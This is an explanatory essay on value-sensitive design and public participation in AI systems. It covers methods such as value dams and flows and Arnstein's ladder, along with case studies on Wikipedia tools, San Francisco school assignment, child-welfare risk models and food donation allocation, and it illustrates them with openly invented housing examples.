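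Grouping also requires interpretation. One representative worried that a video call would make patients less accountable when they lied to get a sick note. The representative named accountability as the value at stake, and the expert added honesty. The team decided which values were "core" by counting how often each came up, though Spiekermann and Winkler warn that relying on frequency can lead the expert to overlook more important values. They advise the expert to use judgement and then check the result with the stakeholders.

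Company leaders then rank the core values against the business mission, their own sense of duty, and laws and human rights agreements. In this case, the researchers spread the 14 groups on a table and discussed them with the chief executive. They recommended putting knowledge first, which would have made the service a place for doctors to help each other with difficult diagnoses. He chose equality instead, so that any patient could reach a good specialist regardless of money or insurance. The choice affected the architecture, because the service for doctors would store and share a lot of patient data and need strong security, while the one he chose could keep very little.

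He then spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, which refused to cooperate, and eventually gave up on ranking doctors. The stakeholders had foreseen this kind of trouble. But this account comes from the method's own developers, and nobody tried the alternative they recommended. A few conversations with doctors might also have revealed, without ethical theory, that they disliked being ranked.

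The question from duty ethics partly meets Manders-Huits's objection, because a student may want an easy sick note without wanting everyone to be able to get one. But people's answers still show only what they endorse, and a resident could sincerely want every neighbourhood protected from newcomers. Spiekermann and Winkler offer a more ambitious reply, based on the philosopher Max Scheler's view that values exist independently of anyone's opinion and form a natural hierarchy. Spiekermann and Winkler place respect above efficiency because one can always ask what efficiency is good for, whereas respect is worthwhile in itself.

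Someone who doesn't share Scheler's view of values has little reason to accept that ranking. The ranking also ignores how much of each value is gained or lost. Speed of placement is good only for what it brings, but a family that spends two extra months in a hotel room loses a great deal, and a small gain in some higher value might not make up for it. The procedure's more modest safeguards seem easier to defend. The priorities must stay within the limits set by law and human rights, and the company must seriously consider dropping the product.

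After the ranking, the expert refines each value's definition, drawing on sources such as data protection law, and breaks it down into "value qualities". For privacy, these include patients' control over their data, its security, and anonymity. The team then derives requirements for each quality and numbers them so that anyone can trace them to a core value. It should also set a minimum threshold for each requirement. For example, to prevent bias against uninsured patients, the start-up could leave insurance status off the doctor's screen. Other requirements involve no software, such as getting specialists to agree to treat poor patients at a price they can afford, since a referral would not help them otherwise.

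The rest of the process depends on risk. If failing to meet a requirement could break the law or harm someone's life or health, engineers list the realistic threats to that requirement and choose a control for each. For other requirements, they can mostly work as usual and do a lighter version of the same analysis. Executives sign the priorities, and engineers sign the risks they accept. If nobody is willing to sign, Spiekermann and Winkler see that as a good reason to reconsider the decision.

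### Choosing between designs with dams and flows

A team that has ranked its values still has to choose between features. The value dams and flows method is a way to make this choice in two rounds. Designers first remove any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to (the dams). They then favour the remaining options that many people find appealing (the flows). Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have used a threshold of roughly 7 to 10 percent for a dam, and they consider the right figure an open question.

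Here are invented results from 100 parents who rated four features of the housing tool, with a stricter threshold of 5 percent for comparison:

| Feature | Strongly object | Find it appealing | Dropped at 5%? | Dropped at 7%? | Dropped at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the child's school record | 12 | 55 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank places near the current school first | 6 | 70 | Yes | No | No |
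| Text each offer to every phone number on file | 4 | 80 | No | No | No |
| Show the date each place becomes free | 1 | 85 | No | No | No |

Suppose the four parents who object to the text messages have left violent partners whose numbers are still on file. A message could reveal to one of those partners where the family is going to live. The four parents make up 4 percent of the sample, too few to block the feature on their own at any of the three thresholds. Because 80 parents like the feature, it becomes a flow, and the designers give it a prominent place.

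In small studies, a percentage threshold is less precise than it looks. With 18 participants, as in the study of phone apps for parents and teenagers, one person is 5.6 percent and two are 11.1 percent, so any threshold from 7 to 10 percent means two people. With 12, one person is 8.3 percent, which is enough to block an option at a 7 percent threshold but not at a 10 percent one.

Designers could count objections within each stakeholder group instead of across the whole sample. All the parents who had left violent partners objected. Counting by group works only if the designers know that the group exists and who belongs to it. Asking every strong objector for a reason would also help, since one parent's explanation should be enough to stop the text messages.

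Reasons also matter for the opposite error. If the council surveyed residents, 10 percent of them could probably block any placement in their street. The method gives equal weight to a frightened parent and a hostile neighbour, so Manders-Huits's objection applies to it. The method is safer for choosing among options that are already morally acceptable.

A team may be able to keep a feature despite a dam by changing the rules around it. A large software company used dams and flows for an internal system where employees shared code and answered each other's questions. The design team chose technical features, such as anonymous posting, together with management policies, such as whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews. An employee who would object to a public record of their questions might accept it if managers could not use it against them. Similarly, the housing tool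 could send its messages only to a number that the parent has just confirmed.

### From a value to a testable requirement

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's values hierarchy has three levels: a value at the top, norms for what to do or achieve for its sake in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* similarly describes VSD as translating core values into standards and then into requirements. Designers make each level more specific than the one above it, and they should be able to explain which norm and value each requirement serves.

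For stability at school, the housing team might write:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | The child keeps the people and routines he or she depends on |
| Norm | A placement should not force a child to leave the current school |
| Requirement | If a suitable place within 30 minutes of the school is free, the tool ranks at least one such place in its top three |
| Test | The tool does this in at least 95 percent of last year's cases where such a place was free |

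If the council had 400 cases last year and a suitable place near the school was free in 240 of them, the tool would have to rank such a place in its top three in at least 228 of those 240 cases to pass. Unlike "stability", this requirement is specific enough for an engineer to check in an afternoon.

Some of the meaning disappears at each step. The value concerns people and routines, but the norm mentions only the school, not the teacher or grandmother a child may depend on. The 30-minute limit came from one parent who had to get to work afterwards. The test also leaves out the 160 families who had no suitable place available. The tool could get a perfect score even if all 160 had to move their children, because a ranking cannot create places. To help them, the council would have to rent flats near schools or pay for transport, and a team that writes requirements only for the software will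 miss this.

The team could also have chosen a different norm for stability, such as avoiding frequent changes of school, and required that no child change schools more than once in 12 months. If the boy in the earlier interview last changed schools 14 months ago, a place across the city would meet that requirement, even though he would lose the teacher he finally talks to. The same place would not meet the original norm, yet both norms are reasonable interpretations of stability. Van de Poel, quoted in *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, acknowledges that this work is "hardly deductive" and requires the designer's judgement and creativity.

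Numbering the requirements, as in value-based engineering, shows which value each one is supposed to serve but not whether it does. To check, the team could show parents some cases that pass the test and ask whether anything is wrong with those cases.

### Using conflicts to find missing values

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose a way to find such cases systematically. They work on self-driving vehicles and other automated traffic systems, and they look for conflicts, by which they mean situations where no available option satisfies every relevant goal or value. Their method has five steps:

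1. Developers make rough, cautious assumptions about what stakeholders value.
2. They build a simple model of the vehicle and the people around it, giving each a set of goals, beliefs and possible actions.
3. Software searches the model for situations in which goals conflict.
4. Stakeholders discuss those situations, either in outline or as simulations.
5. Developers correct the values and the model, then repeat the search and the discussion until the result reflects what stakeholders expect.

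For example, a cyclist may feel intimidated when automated cars pass too close. The developers model the overtaking, including the distances the car treats as safe, and initially give the cyclist's comfort little weight. The search then finds situations where the car obeys the law but the cyclist is uncomfortable. When cyclists see these situations with different lighting and road surfaces, they may mention splashing water, noise or a blocked view, none of which was in the original model.

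Developers can also use the model to find where to fix the problem. If the car cannot detect that cyclists are uncomfortable, developers can improve its sensors. They can also forbid close overtaking or relax the goal of a short journey. Some conflicts will appear only on the road, so Rakow and colleagues want vehicles to keep logs that developers can compare with complaints. A log of speed and distance would not explain a complaint about splashing, so developers may also have to record whether the road is wet.

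This could work well for the housing tool. The team could look for past cases in which every place available to a family fell short in some way, and ask parents what they would have done. Parents would be reacting to a real shortage instead of one an interviewer invented, and their reasons might reveal a value missing from the list.

So far, though, the method is a proposal, and Rakow and colleagues report no trial with stakeholders. The software can find conflicts only between things that developers have put in the model, so completely new values have to come from the people who look at the results. If no situation includes a wet road, a cyclist may not think to mention splashing. As with interviews, someone also has to judge when the list is good enough to stop.

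### How often projects reach the technical work

Many VSD projects stop before anyone writes a requirement. Cociancig and Heuer say researchers frequently neglect VSD's technical investigations, citing Gerdes and Frandsen's 2023 review of almost three decades of literature and an earlier review by Winkler and Spiekermann. Winkler and Spiekermann examined 17 projects and found that the researchers usually translated values into design themselves, with little input from stakeholders. Only four projects explicitly reported repeating an investigation.

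Cociancig and Heuer did not find the same neglect in AI research. Of their 37 studies, 21 included conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. But only one reported repeating any phase, and many described their technical work in terms as vague as "technical analyses" or "prototype developments". A study can therefore count as including a technical investigation even if it contains no testable requirements.

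These figures cover only published research, so a company that followed IEEE 7000 and published nothing would not appear in them. The reviewers searched abstracts for the phrase "value sensitive design" and excluded studies that modified the method.

Cociancig and Heuer call the translation of values into requirements a major blind spot. They recommend replacing it with more robust methods, or at least checking it against them, for instance by comparing the design with existing systems or showing designers a digital mock-up. Designers may well spot a requirement that is impossible to build, but only the parents can say whether a 30-minute journey is what they meant by stability.

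## How much participants decide

Suppose the parents tell the housing team that a 30-minute journey limit is not what they meant by stability. If the team is only consulting them, it can note the comment and keep the requirement. If the parents help shape the design, they can work out a better limit with the team, though the council may still reject it. If the parents decide, the team must leave the requirement out of the tool until they agree to it. The team could collect the same list of values in all three cases.

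### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale for these differences comes from city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) examined US federal programmes that claimed to involve poor residents, including Model Cities, on which she had advised the government. She defines participation as the power of people excluded from politics and the economy to help set goals and allocate money. Her ladder has eight rungs. The housing examples are invented.

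| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | Housing example |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A families' organization runs the placement service and decides whether to use a tool |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Parents hold most of the seats on the board that approves the tool |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Parents and the council negotiate the requirements |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | The council picks two parents for a board of twelve |
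| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Parents answer a survey about their values |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Parents get a leaflet explaining the ranking |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Parents attend a class on having realistic expectations |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Parents sign a letter supporting a tool that nobody has explained to them |

On this scale, most of the interviews, stories and surveys that designers use to draw out values count as consultation, the fourth rung, however well designers conduct them. Participants rise higher only if they also have some say in how their answers are used.

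Arnstein calls her ladder a simplification, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither the poor nor the powerful are a single bloc. For example, a board with a majority of parents could still outvote the few parents who have left violent partners.

A formal vote can also give participants little influence. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents discussed a plan for six small playgrounds in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. Several black representatives pointed out that the white district would get four of them. A city official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs, which most of the residents did not understand, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that a fairer distribution was affordable.

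Powerlessness can also distort people's answers. Arnstein describes many surveys in which poor housewives said they most wanted playgrounds for young children. Most of the women did not know their other options and assumed that a small request had the best chance. Arnstein suspects they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option. Similarly, a parent who assumes that the council will never rent flats near schools may ask only for a shorter bus journey, and the housing team will record the parent's guess about what the council might grant as a value.

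### What is still open when people are asked

Officials in New Haven, Connecticut, held a large public meeting to consult residents on a Model Cities grant proposal. Residents asked why they had not helped to write it. The director told them it was only a request for planning money and they would be deeply involved later. He then asked for a show of hands on each part of the proposal, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who was in favour of motherhood. The residents could confirm that they valued health, but somebody else had already decided what to propose.

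The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose the council buys the housing tool and then interviews parents, and one says that a caseworker who knows the family should choose the place, without any software. The team might code this answer as "human contact" and give it a weight of 0.2, or add a button for phoning the caseworker. Either might improve the tool, but the parent was asking the council not to use it. Every set of weights produces a ranking, so no weight can express that request, and someone has to be able to act on it outside the list of values.

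Van de Wal and colleagues point out that a government deciding whether to deploy an AI system may need to add safeguards, leave some cases to human judgement, or not deploy the system at all. Value-sensitive design can reveal the values in conflict, but it has no criteria for choosing between these outcomes. Value-based engineering calls for a company to consider dropping its product, but leaves the choice to the company.

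Asking people early also has a drawback, because they know less about what they are deciding. Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, notes that participants can hardly judge an AI system's effects during design, since many appear only after long use. Parents who meet before the council buys a system have the most freedom to decide, but they also have the least information. The council could ask them before the purchase and again after a trial, provided that its contract lets it stop using the system.

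The council would also have to decide who holds the right to refuse. If everyone the tool affects held it, residents who do not want homeless families nearby could block the whole service. If only parents held it, those who already have a good place to live might reject a tool that would help families still waiting. These are reasons to be careful about who holds the right, and they apply equally when only officials hold it.

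### What 80 AI projects left open

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined how much influence participants have had in AI research. They compared nine traditions of participation, including participatory design, value-sensitive design and social choice theory, which combines individual preferences mathematically. From these they drew four questions about any project: why it involves people, which decisions are open to them, who takes part, and what form participation takes.

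For each question, a project can use one of four modes of participation. It may consult people, for instance by having them rank policies. It may include them in discussing options that experts have prepared, or collaborate with them on new options. Finally, participants may own the process and decide both how it runs and how it ends. Delgado and colleagues build on Arnstein but do not assume that every project should aim for ownership.

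They searched the computing conferences in the ACM Digital Library and three major AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI), first for terms such as "participatory design" and "co-design", then for broader terms such as "value-sensitive" and "deliberation". They kept papers that described designing an AI system with participatory techniques and left out those that only called for participation or criticized it. Two researchers coded the resulting 80 papers and settled disagreements by discussion.

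| Question | What the 80 projects did |
|---|---|
| Why involve people? | All 80 wanted to improve the user experience, and 52 to align the AI with people's preferences and values. Eight involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose. |
| What is on the table? | All 80 let people influence the user interface. Eight took input on the model, such as its features, objective or decision thresholds. None let people rule out AI. |
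| Who takes part? | Project leaders chose the participants in 74. Six worked through relationships with a community. Three involved community stakeholders throughout. |
| What form does it take? | Sixty-eight elicited preferences or values, and 57 of those engaged people only once. Eighteen of the 80 went back to the same people. |

In the review, eight projects, or 10 percent, involved people in setting the system's purpose. Gautam cites the review but gives the number as ten. By either count, very few projects let people influence the purpose, though nearly all let them influence the screens.

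The sampling weakens the finding that nobody could rule out AI, because a paper had to describe the design of an AI system to be included. If participants had talked a team out of using AI, the team would probably have had no such system to describe. Delgado and colleagues themselves attribute the finding to the projects being AI projects from the start. To learn how often people manage to refuse a system, researchers would have to start with proposals or purchasing plans and track what happens to them.

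The counts also depend on what researchers chose to report, and they exclude journals and policy reports. Still, participation may be less extensive in AI than in design generally. Wacnik, Daly and Verma (2024), in *Participatory Design*, reviewed 88 design articles published up to May 2022 and found that 65 described participation at several stages. The two reviews measured different things, since a project can involve different people at each stage without involving anyone throughout. Wacnik and colleagues also searched only for "participatory design", while the AI review's broader search terms would have included projects with more modest aims.

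To learn why participants had so little influence, Delgado and colleagues invited 23 of the papers' authors to an interview, and 12 agreed. Seven worked in universities, three in industry, one at a non-profit and one in the public sector. Many said their organizations discussed with stakeholders how to deploy AI, but rarely whether to deploy it at all. In companies, management targets limited what was negotiable. Academics had to publish quickly and find funding, which made long relationships with a community difficult. One interviewee admitted to starting with people who were easy to contact, and regretted leaving out the groups the system was supposed to benefit.

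Some doubted that participants could take on larger decisions without a lot of explanation, because people cannot discuss technical choices they do not understand. Another, who was building a system to allocate resources, found that many participants had changed their priorities by the end of the exercise. For example, someone who began by wanting resources nearby might start to wonder about poverty elsewhere. Projects that engage people only once could easily miss such changes and record only people's initial priorities.

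All the interviewees had run or worked on projects, so the study has no first-hand evidence of how participants saw their own influence. Delgado and colleagues call for future research to ask participants about this.

### Does participation without power do harm?

Critics argue that weak participation can be worse than none because it lends legitimacy to decisions already made. An organization chooses to use AI, asks people about the details, and then presents their involvement as a sign that they support the system. Arnstein made a similar complaint about consultation, saying it gives officials evidence that they have gone through the required motions. Delgado and colleagues cite similar work on AI by Sloane and colleagues, who distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warn that participation can be tokenistic or extractive and can reinforce existing power inequalities.

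Gautam uses the term "AI realism", modelled on Mark Fisher's "capitalist realism", for the belief that AI is inevitable. He argues that if every workshop takes AI for granted, workshops strengthen that belief even when participants criticize the system being discussed. He gives the example of Danish clinicians who had to record patient data in new ways for an AI system, although their existing records served them well enough. They had no way to refuse and devised workarounds. Gautam wants designers to present non-AI alternatives and to question efficiency as the measure of success. He also wants them to show participants the human labour a system requires, such as labelling data, before participants decide whether to have the system.

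The evidence supports only part of this argument. The 80 projects show that participants rarely influence a system's purpose, but they don't show that consulting people makes them, or anyone else, more willing to accept the system. Gautam suspects that companies benefit from a facade of participation, whereas the interviewees mostly attributed the limits on participation to time, money and management priorities. In New Haven, empty consultation seems to have provoked resistance rather than the acceptance critics fear. Residents recognised that the consultation was empty and demanded control of the programme.

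Defenders of consultation reply that it still reveals values designers miss. One interviewee, who often had only two hours with participants, thought this "better than nothing". In an example from Arnstein herself, planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to drop the classes and create credit institutions instead.

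The Denver planners could still change what the programme was for. If they had already hired the teachers, the residents might have influenced little more than the timetable. Delgado and colleagues also deny that participation is always "better than nothing", because a token exercise can replace a more meaningful one.

An experiment could test both claims. Several councils could introduce the same housing tool, with some randomly assigned to consult parents and the rest to let parents approve or reject it. Researchers would record who first raised each value, what the council changed because of it, and whether the tool went ahead. If consultation produced equally good lists of values and as many changes, designers would have less reason to think they must share power to identify values. If parents with a veto raised concerns that consulted parents kept to themselves, as Arnstein's playground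 surveys suggest they might, the critics would have a stronger case.

The claim about legitimacy needs a separate test. Researchers could describe the tool to three groups of the public, telling the first nothing about participation, the second that the designers had consulted families, and the third that the designers had consulted families but given them no power to reject the tool. If approval was higher in the second group than in the first, but not in the third, publishing what participants could decide might be enough to prevent undeserved credit. If approval was equally higher in the second and third groups, consultation would be making the tool more credible even to people who knew the families couldn't reject it.

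Neither experiment would settle whether parents ought to decide. Delgado and colleagues distinguish instrumental reasons for participation, which are about getting better results, from normative ones, which are about including the people affected by a decision because it is right in itself. Someone with normative reasons would want parents to have a real say even if the list of values came out the same.

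### The EU's impact assessment

The EU's AI Act will require some organizations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk AI system. Article 27 applies this requirement to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must record how they will use the system, for how long and how often, as well as which categories of people it is likely to affect and what specific harms those people risk. They must also describe the human oversight and what they will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

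The article does not require them to consult anyone in those categories. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory version of the assessment, notes that Recital 96 of the Act suggests involving stakeholders, but recitals explain a law and do not create duties by themselves. If the housing tool counted as high-risk, a council in the EU could therefore list "homeless families" and "a change of school" without meeting a family, though it would list the change of school only if someone on its staff thought of it.

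Consultation might also happen through EU data protection law, which requires many of the same organizations to assess the risks of using personal data and to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets them refer to that assessment, or include parts of it, in their fundamental rights assessment. But those views would concern the use of data, and might come only from people whose data the system uses.

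The assessment comes before deployment, but often after someone has built or bought the system. Consulting families at that stage would be too late for them to influence the tool's purpose, though the council could still decide not to use it. Article 27 does not let the families make that decision, and it does not forbid deployment if the assessment finds serious risks. The council must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, which gives that regulator a chance to ask questions.

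As of late 2026, none of this is compulsory yet. The omnibus, dated 27 July 2026 in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed the duty for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission has invited comments on a draft questionnaire for the assessment. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note for EU-funded researchers, partly covers participation but is not official guidance. The final questionnaire could still ask whom the organization consulted, what those people could change, and whether anyone asked the organization not to use the system.

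## What participation has found in AI projects

Delgado and colleagues found that most AI projects that involve people only consult them. Five projects published between 2018 and 2022 show what researchers can learn from consultation. Two concern Wikipedia, and the others concern school places, child protection and donated food. The researchers consulted people at different stages. In the food project, they did so before the algorithm existed. In the school places project, they did so after San Francisco's school board had voted to scrap its algorithm. In the child protection project, they asked whether agencies should use algorithms at all.

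### Keeping people in charge on Wikipedia

A WikiProject is a group of volunteers who improve Wikipedia's coverage of a topic, such as military history. There were once more than 2,000, but by July 2017 only 506 were active. For *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (2018), Zhu, Yu and colleagues built software to recommend new members to the projects' organizers. They used earlier research to identify the needs of newcomers and of Wikipedia as a whole. To learn what organizers wanted, they posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied.

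The organizers preferred to recruit editors with some experience, but Wikipedia as a whole also needs to keep beginners, who often leave soon after they start. Some organizers cared only about whether newcomers shared a project's interests, although earlier research had found that newcomers also do well if they already know its members. The team could have automated the invitations, but organizers wanted to keep choosing and inviting people themselves, and one objected to a system that would "coldly spam invites by algorithm".

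Zhu and colleagues used a version of value dams and flows to turn these answers into a design. They ruled out full automation because some organizers objected to it. They built four recommendation methods to accommodate the different views of fit. Two matched an editor's past edits to a project's topic, one checked whether the editor had written to current members, and one checked whether the editor had worked on the same articles as members. The software ranked beginners (5 to 99 edits) separately from experienced newcomers (100 to 999) so that the experienced newcomers would not crowd out the beginners.

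Over six months, 16 organizers received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. They invited beginners about as often as experienced newcomers (32 percent versus 34 percent). The first batch of recommendations included people whom Wikipedia had blocked or warned for vandalism, so the team added a filter to exclude them, a requirement the survey had missed. It also rewrote the explanations to tell organizers what each person might contribute, instead of summarizing research on why members stay.

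Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, studied ORES (the Objective Revision Evaluation Service), a widely used system that predicts the quality of Wikipedia edits and articles. Other tools use its scores to show volunteers which edits may need undoing. ORES had been online since 2015 and covered 42 language editions. The team interviewed 16 people: Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES; an intern who had helped build it; three other Wikimedia Foundation staff; two outside researchers; two volunteer developers; and seven editors.

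Halfaker had designed ORES so that others could reproduce its scores and experiment with them. The interviewees largely agreed on five further values: ORES should reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, leave final decisions to people, support different ways of working, encourage a wider range of editors, and help the community judge which people and algorithms to trust. Smith and colleagues found most of the tension between the values themselves, although they had expected different groups to emphasize different values.

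A Spanish Wikipedia bot called Patrobot shows how serious that tension can become. Its developer took up the invitation to experiment and had it undo any edit that ORES scored as more likely vandalism than not. At that setting, only a quarter of the flagged edits were vandalism. Patrobot ran for weeks, and the community had no way to turn it off. One volunteer developer told the interviewers that any such bot needs a "stop" button.

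Another conflict was over what information about an editor ORES should use. Halfaker had left out the warnings editors had received, which he compared to rap sheets. He estimated that this almost doubled the number of edits volunteers had to review. A designer who had heard only that volunteers were overworked would probably have included the warnings.

Halfaker was both a participant in the study and a co-author. He helped recruit interviewees, but his co-authors kept him out of the analysis and the writing of the results. They also posted a draft on a Wikipedia forum, where editors agreed with the five values. The study produced 25 recommendations but does not report any changes to ORES resulting from them.

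### Why San Francisco's school algorithm failed its own values

San Francisco's school district had stated clearly that it wanted less segregation, fair access to good schools and a transparent process. In 2011 it adopted an algorithm that economists had recommended for similar reasons, but by 2018 segregation had increased. In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) investigated why by interviewing 13 parents, reading 128 Reddit posts and comments by people who had used the system, and analysing 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017.

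Families could rank any of the district's schools. Each elementary school gave priority to children who had a brother or sister already there, then to children from the areas with the lowest test scores. The district used a variant of an algorithm called Top Trading Cycles, which in its basic form works like this:

1. Each child points to their favourite school that still has places, and each school points to the remaining child with the highest priority there.
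2. Following these pointers eventually leads to at least one closed loop of children and schools.
3. Every child in a loop gets the school they are pointing to, and leaves the process.
4. The remaining children and schools repeat the steps until everyone has a place or there are no places left.

The method is strategy-proof, meaning that a family cannot get a better school by misreporting its preferences. In theory, this makes it simple and fair, because nobody gains from spending time on tactics. Robertson and colleagues attribute the failure to the theory's assumptions about families and schools.

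| Value | What the design assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Families understand the procedure and rank schools honestly | None of the 13 parents felt they understood it, and parents exchanged conflicting tactics |
| Equity and diversity | Every family can make equal use of a free choice | Time, language and money limited what some families could choose |
| School quality | Competition pushes weaker schools to improve | Reputation and stereotypes affected demand, and unpopular schools lacked the resources to compete |
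| Community | Schools have room for siblings and local children | Some schools could not fit every child in their area |

The share of children who get their first choice, the usual measure of success, missed part of the problem. Among children given priority because of where they lived, 96 percent got their first choice, compared with 58 percent of other children. But in the schools where the priority children enrolled, an average of 45 percent of third graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57 percent in the schools other children attended. Priority did help, since the average in schools near these children was about 32 percent, but it could not help families use schools they had no way of reaching. One parent without a car described being offered a school three blocks uphill for a kindergartner with special needs.

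The algorithm treated each family's ranking of schools as a preference, although some rankings also reflected bus routes or the hours a parent had for visiting schools. A first choice therefore does not show what a family would want if it had a car. The designers had identified equity as a value, but they measured how well the system satisfied families' stated choices.

The interviews had a similar gap, and Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that they heard too little from low-income, Black and Hispanic families. All 12 households that gave their details included someone with a bachelor's degree. The researchers partly made up for this with a presentation by the district's African American Parent Advisory Council. The council warned that Black pupils still faced racism in racially diverse classrooms, which a better matching algorithm would not fix.

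In December 2018, more than a year before the interviews, the board voted to replace the algorithm, so the study did not cause that decision. The district was still designing a replacement when the paper came out. Robertson and colleagues suggest letting families weight factors such as distance or language programmes instead of ranking schools. That could help if the factors include the journey to school without a car.

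### What families wanted instead of a risk score

Child protection agencies in at least seven US states were using or introducing predictive risk models in 2022. These models use government records to estimate how likely a child is to suffer harm, usually to help staff decide which reports to investigate. Supporters say the models make decisions more accurate and consistent. In an earlier study, researchers working with an agency asked families and staff about particular design choices. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a study conducted independently of any agency, asked whether the models should be used at all.

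The researchers held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom agencies had investigated and people who worked in the system, including some who were both. Each workshop began with an explanation of the models, followed by an hour of discussion and an exercise in which participants proposed changes. Two were for parents only, to reduce the risk that professionals would dominate.

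Of the 32 people who answered a survey question on whether current models would lead to better outcomes, 19 disagreed, eight were neutral and five agreed. Many said agencies punished families who needed support, and that a model would bring more of these families under investigation. Those who liked the models mostly hoped the models would reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms took place.

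Participants also interpreted the data differently than the agencies did. A risk model may treat a family's earlier cases as a sign of higher risk. One participant, who had spent 31 years working in the system, said that six earlier cases meant the agency had failed to help six times. Others suggested using the same records to evaluate caseworkers, foster homes and services. Some wanted a tool to show teachers and others who must report suspected abuse when not to report a family and where to send the family for help.

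Participants disagreed even about the more supportive uses. Several liked the idea of using predictions to offer families childcare or money. Others feared that this would put more families under surveillance because, as one said, "people can't ask for help without a report". The disagreement is about whether the agency that offers help should also have the power to remove a child, and a designer who coded both groups' answers as "support for families" would miss it.

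The choice of participants may have shaped these views. Thirteen came through an organization for affected parents, which also trains parent advocates. The workshops excluded children and included only one former foster youth and one adoptee. A young adult who had stayed too long with a violent parent might have put more weight on early intervention. Later groups could read and comment on earlier groups' notes, so the seven workshops were not independent samples of opinion.

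No agency had commissioned the workshops, and Stapleton and colleagues do not report that the workshops changed a model. Opponents in St Paul, Minnesota, had achieved more by organizing. Public bodies there had planned, without consulting residents, to use pupils' data to predict which children might end up in the juvenile justice system. They dropped the plan after parents and teachers campaigned against it.

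### From factors to weights in food donation

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its staff choose which organization receives each donation, and volunteers deliver it. Staff often chose whichever was convenient, and 20 percent of the recipient organizations received 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread food more fairly and save staff time. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations for a year to design one (*WeBuildAI*, 2019).

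The WeBuildAI team first had to identify the factors that should affect a decision. It drew them from *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, in which Lee, Kim and Lizarondo studied what people involved with the charity considered fair. The team kept the factors that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data. These eight factors were travel time, the number of people an organization serves, local access to food, local income, local poverty, time since the last donation, the number of recent donations, and whether the food was a common type.

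That completed value identification, and the team then moved on to value estimation. In the first session, the 23 participants each answered 40 to 50 questions that described two possible recipients and asked which should get the donation. Software used the answers to learn how much weight each person gave to each factor. It assumed that a person judges a recipient by a score,

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ + random error

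where each x is a factor scaled from 0 to 1 and each β is that person's weight for it. The random error allows for the fact that people do not always answer consistently.

In an invented example with two factors, a volunteer and a staff member agree on which factors are relevant but send the food to different places. Pantry A is 15 minutes away in an area with 30 percent poverty, and pantry B is 45 minutes away in an area with 54 percent poverty. Both factors ran from 0 to 60, so dividing by 60 gives A values of 0.25 for travel and 0.5 for poverty, and B values of 0.75 and 0.9. The volunteer, whose weights are −1.2 for travel and 1 for poverty, picks A, which scores 0.2 to B's 0, ignoring the random error. The staff member, who minds travel less and whose weights are −0.5 and 1, picks B, which scores about 0.53 to A's 0.38.

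Participants could also write their own scoring rules. This led one volunteer to notice that she had sometimes favoured large organizations and sometimes small ones, and she decided that size should not matter. Of the fifteen people who completed all the individual sessions, ten chose the model that software had learned from their answers as the one that represented them better, and five chose their own rules.

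For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With three options, a recipient earns two points for each first place and one for each second place. All but one participant wanted some groups to have more influence than others. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organizations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. The rankings below are invented, with one ranking per group, as if its members agreed.

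| Group | Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Far pantry, near pantry, school |
| Recipient organizations | 24 | Far pantry, school, near pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Near pantry, school, far pantry |
| Donors | 11 | Near pantry, school, far pantry |

The far pantry wins with 140 points, ahead of the near pantry with 106 and the school with 54. If each group had 25 votes, the near pantry would win by 125 points to 100. In the real system, three staff members shared the 46 votes, about 15 each.

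Participants could remove a factor during estimation by giving it a weight of zero, as the volunteer effectively did with size, but they could not add one. People in the earlier research had also mentioned how quickly an organization can hand out food, which matters a great deal for perishable donations such as yogurt. This was not among the eight factors, either because too few people had mentioned it or because the team had no reliable data on it. The team also withheld each organization's type and address, because these might suggest the race, gender or age of its clients and bias the answers.

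The clients who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally knew nothing about how the charity worked, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organizations represented them instead. Clients could help identify what mattered through the earlier interviews, but other people decided how much weight to give it.

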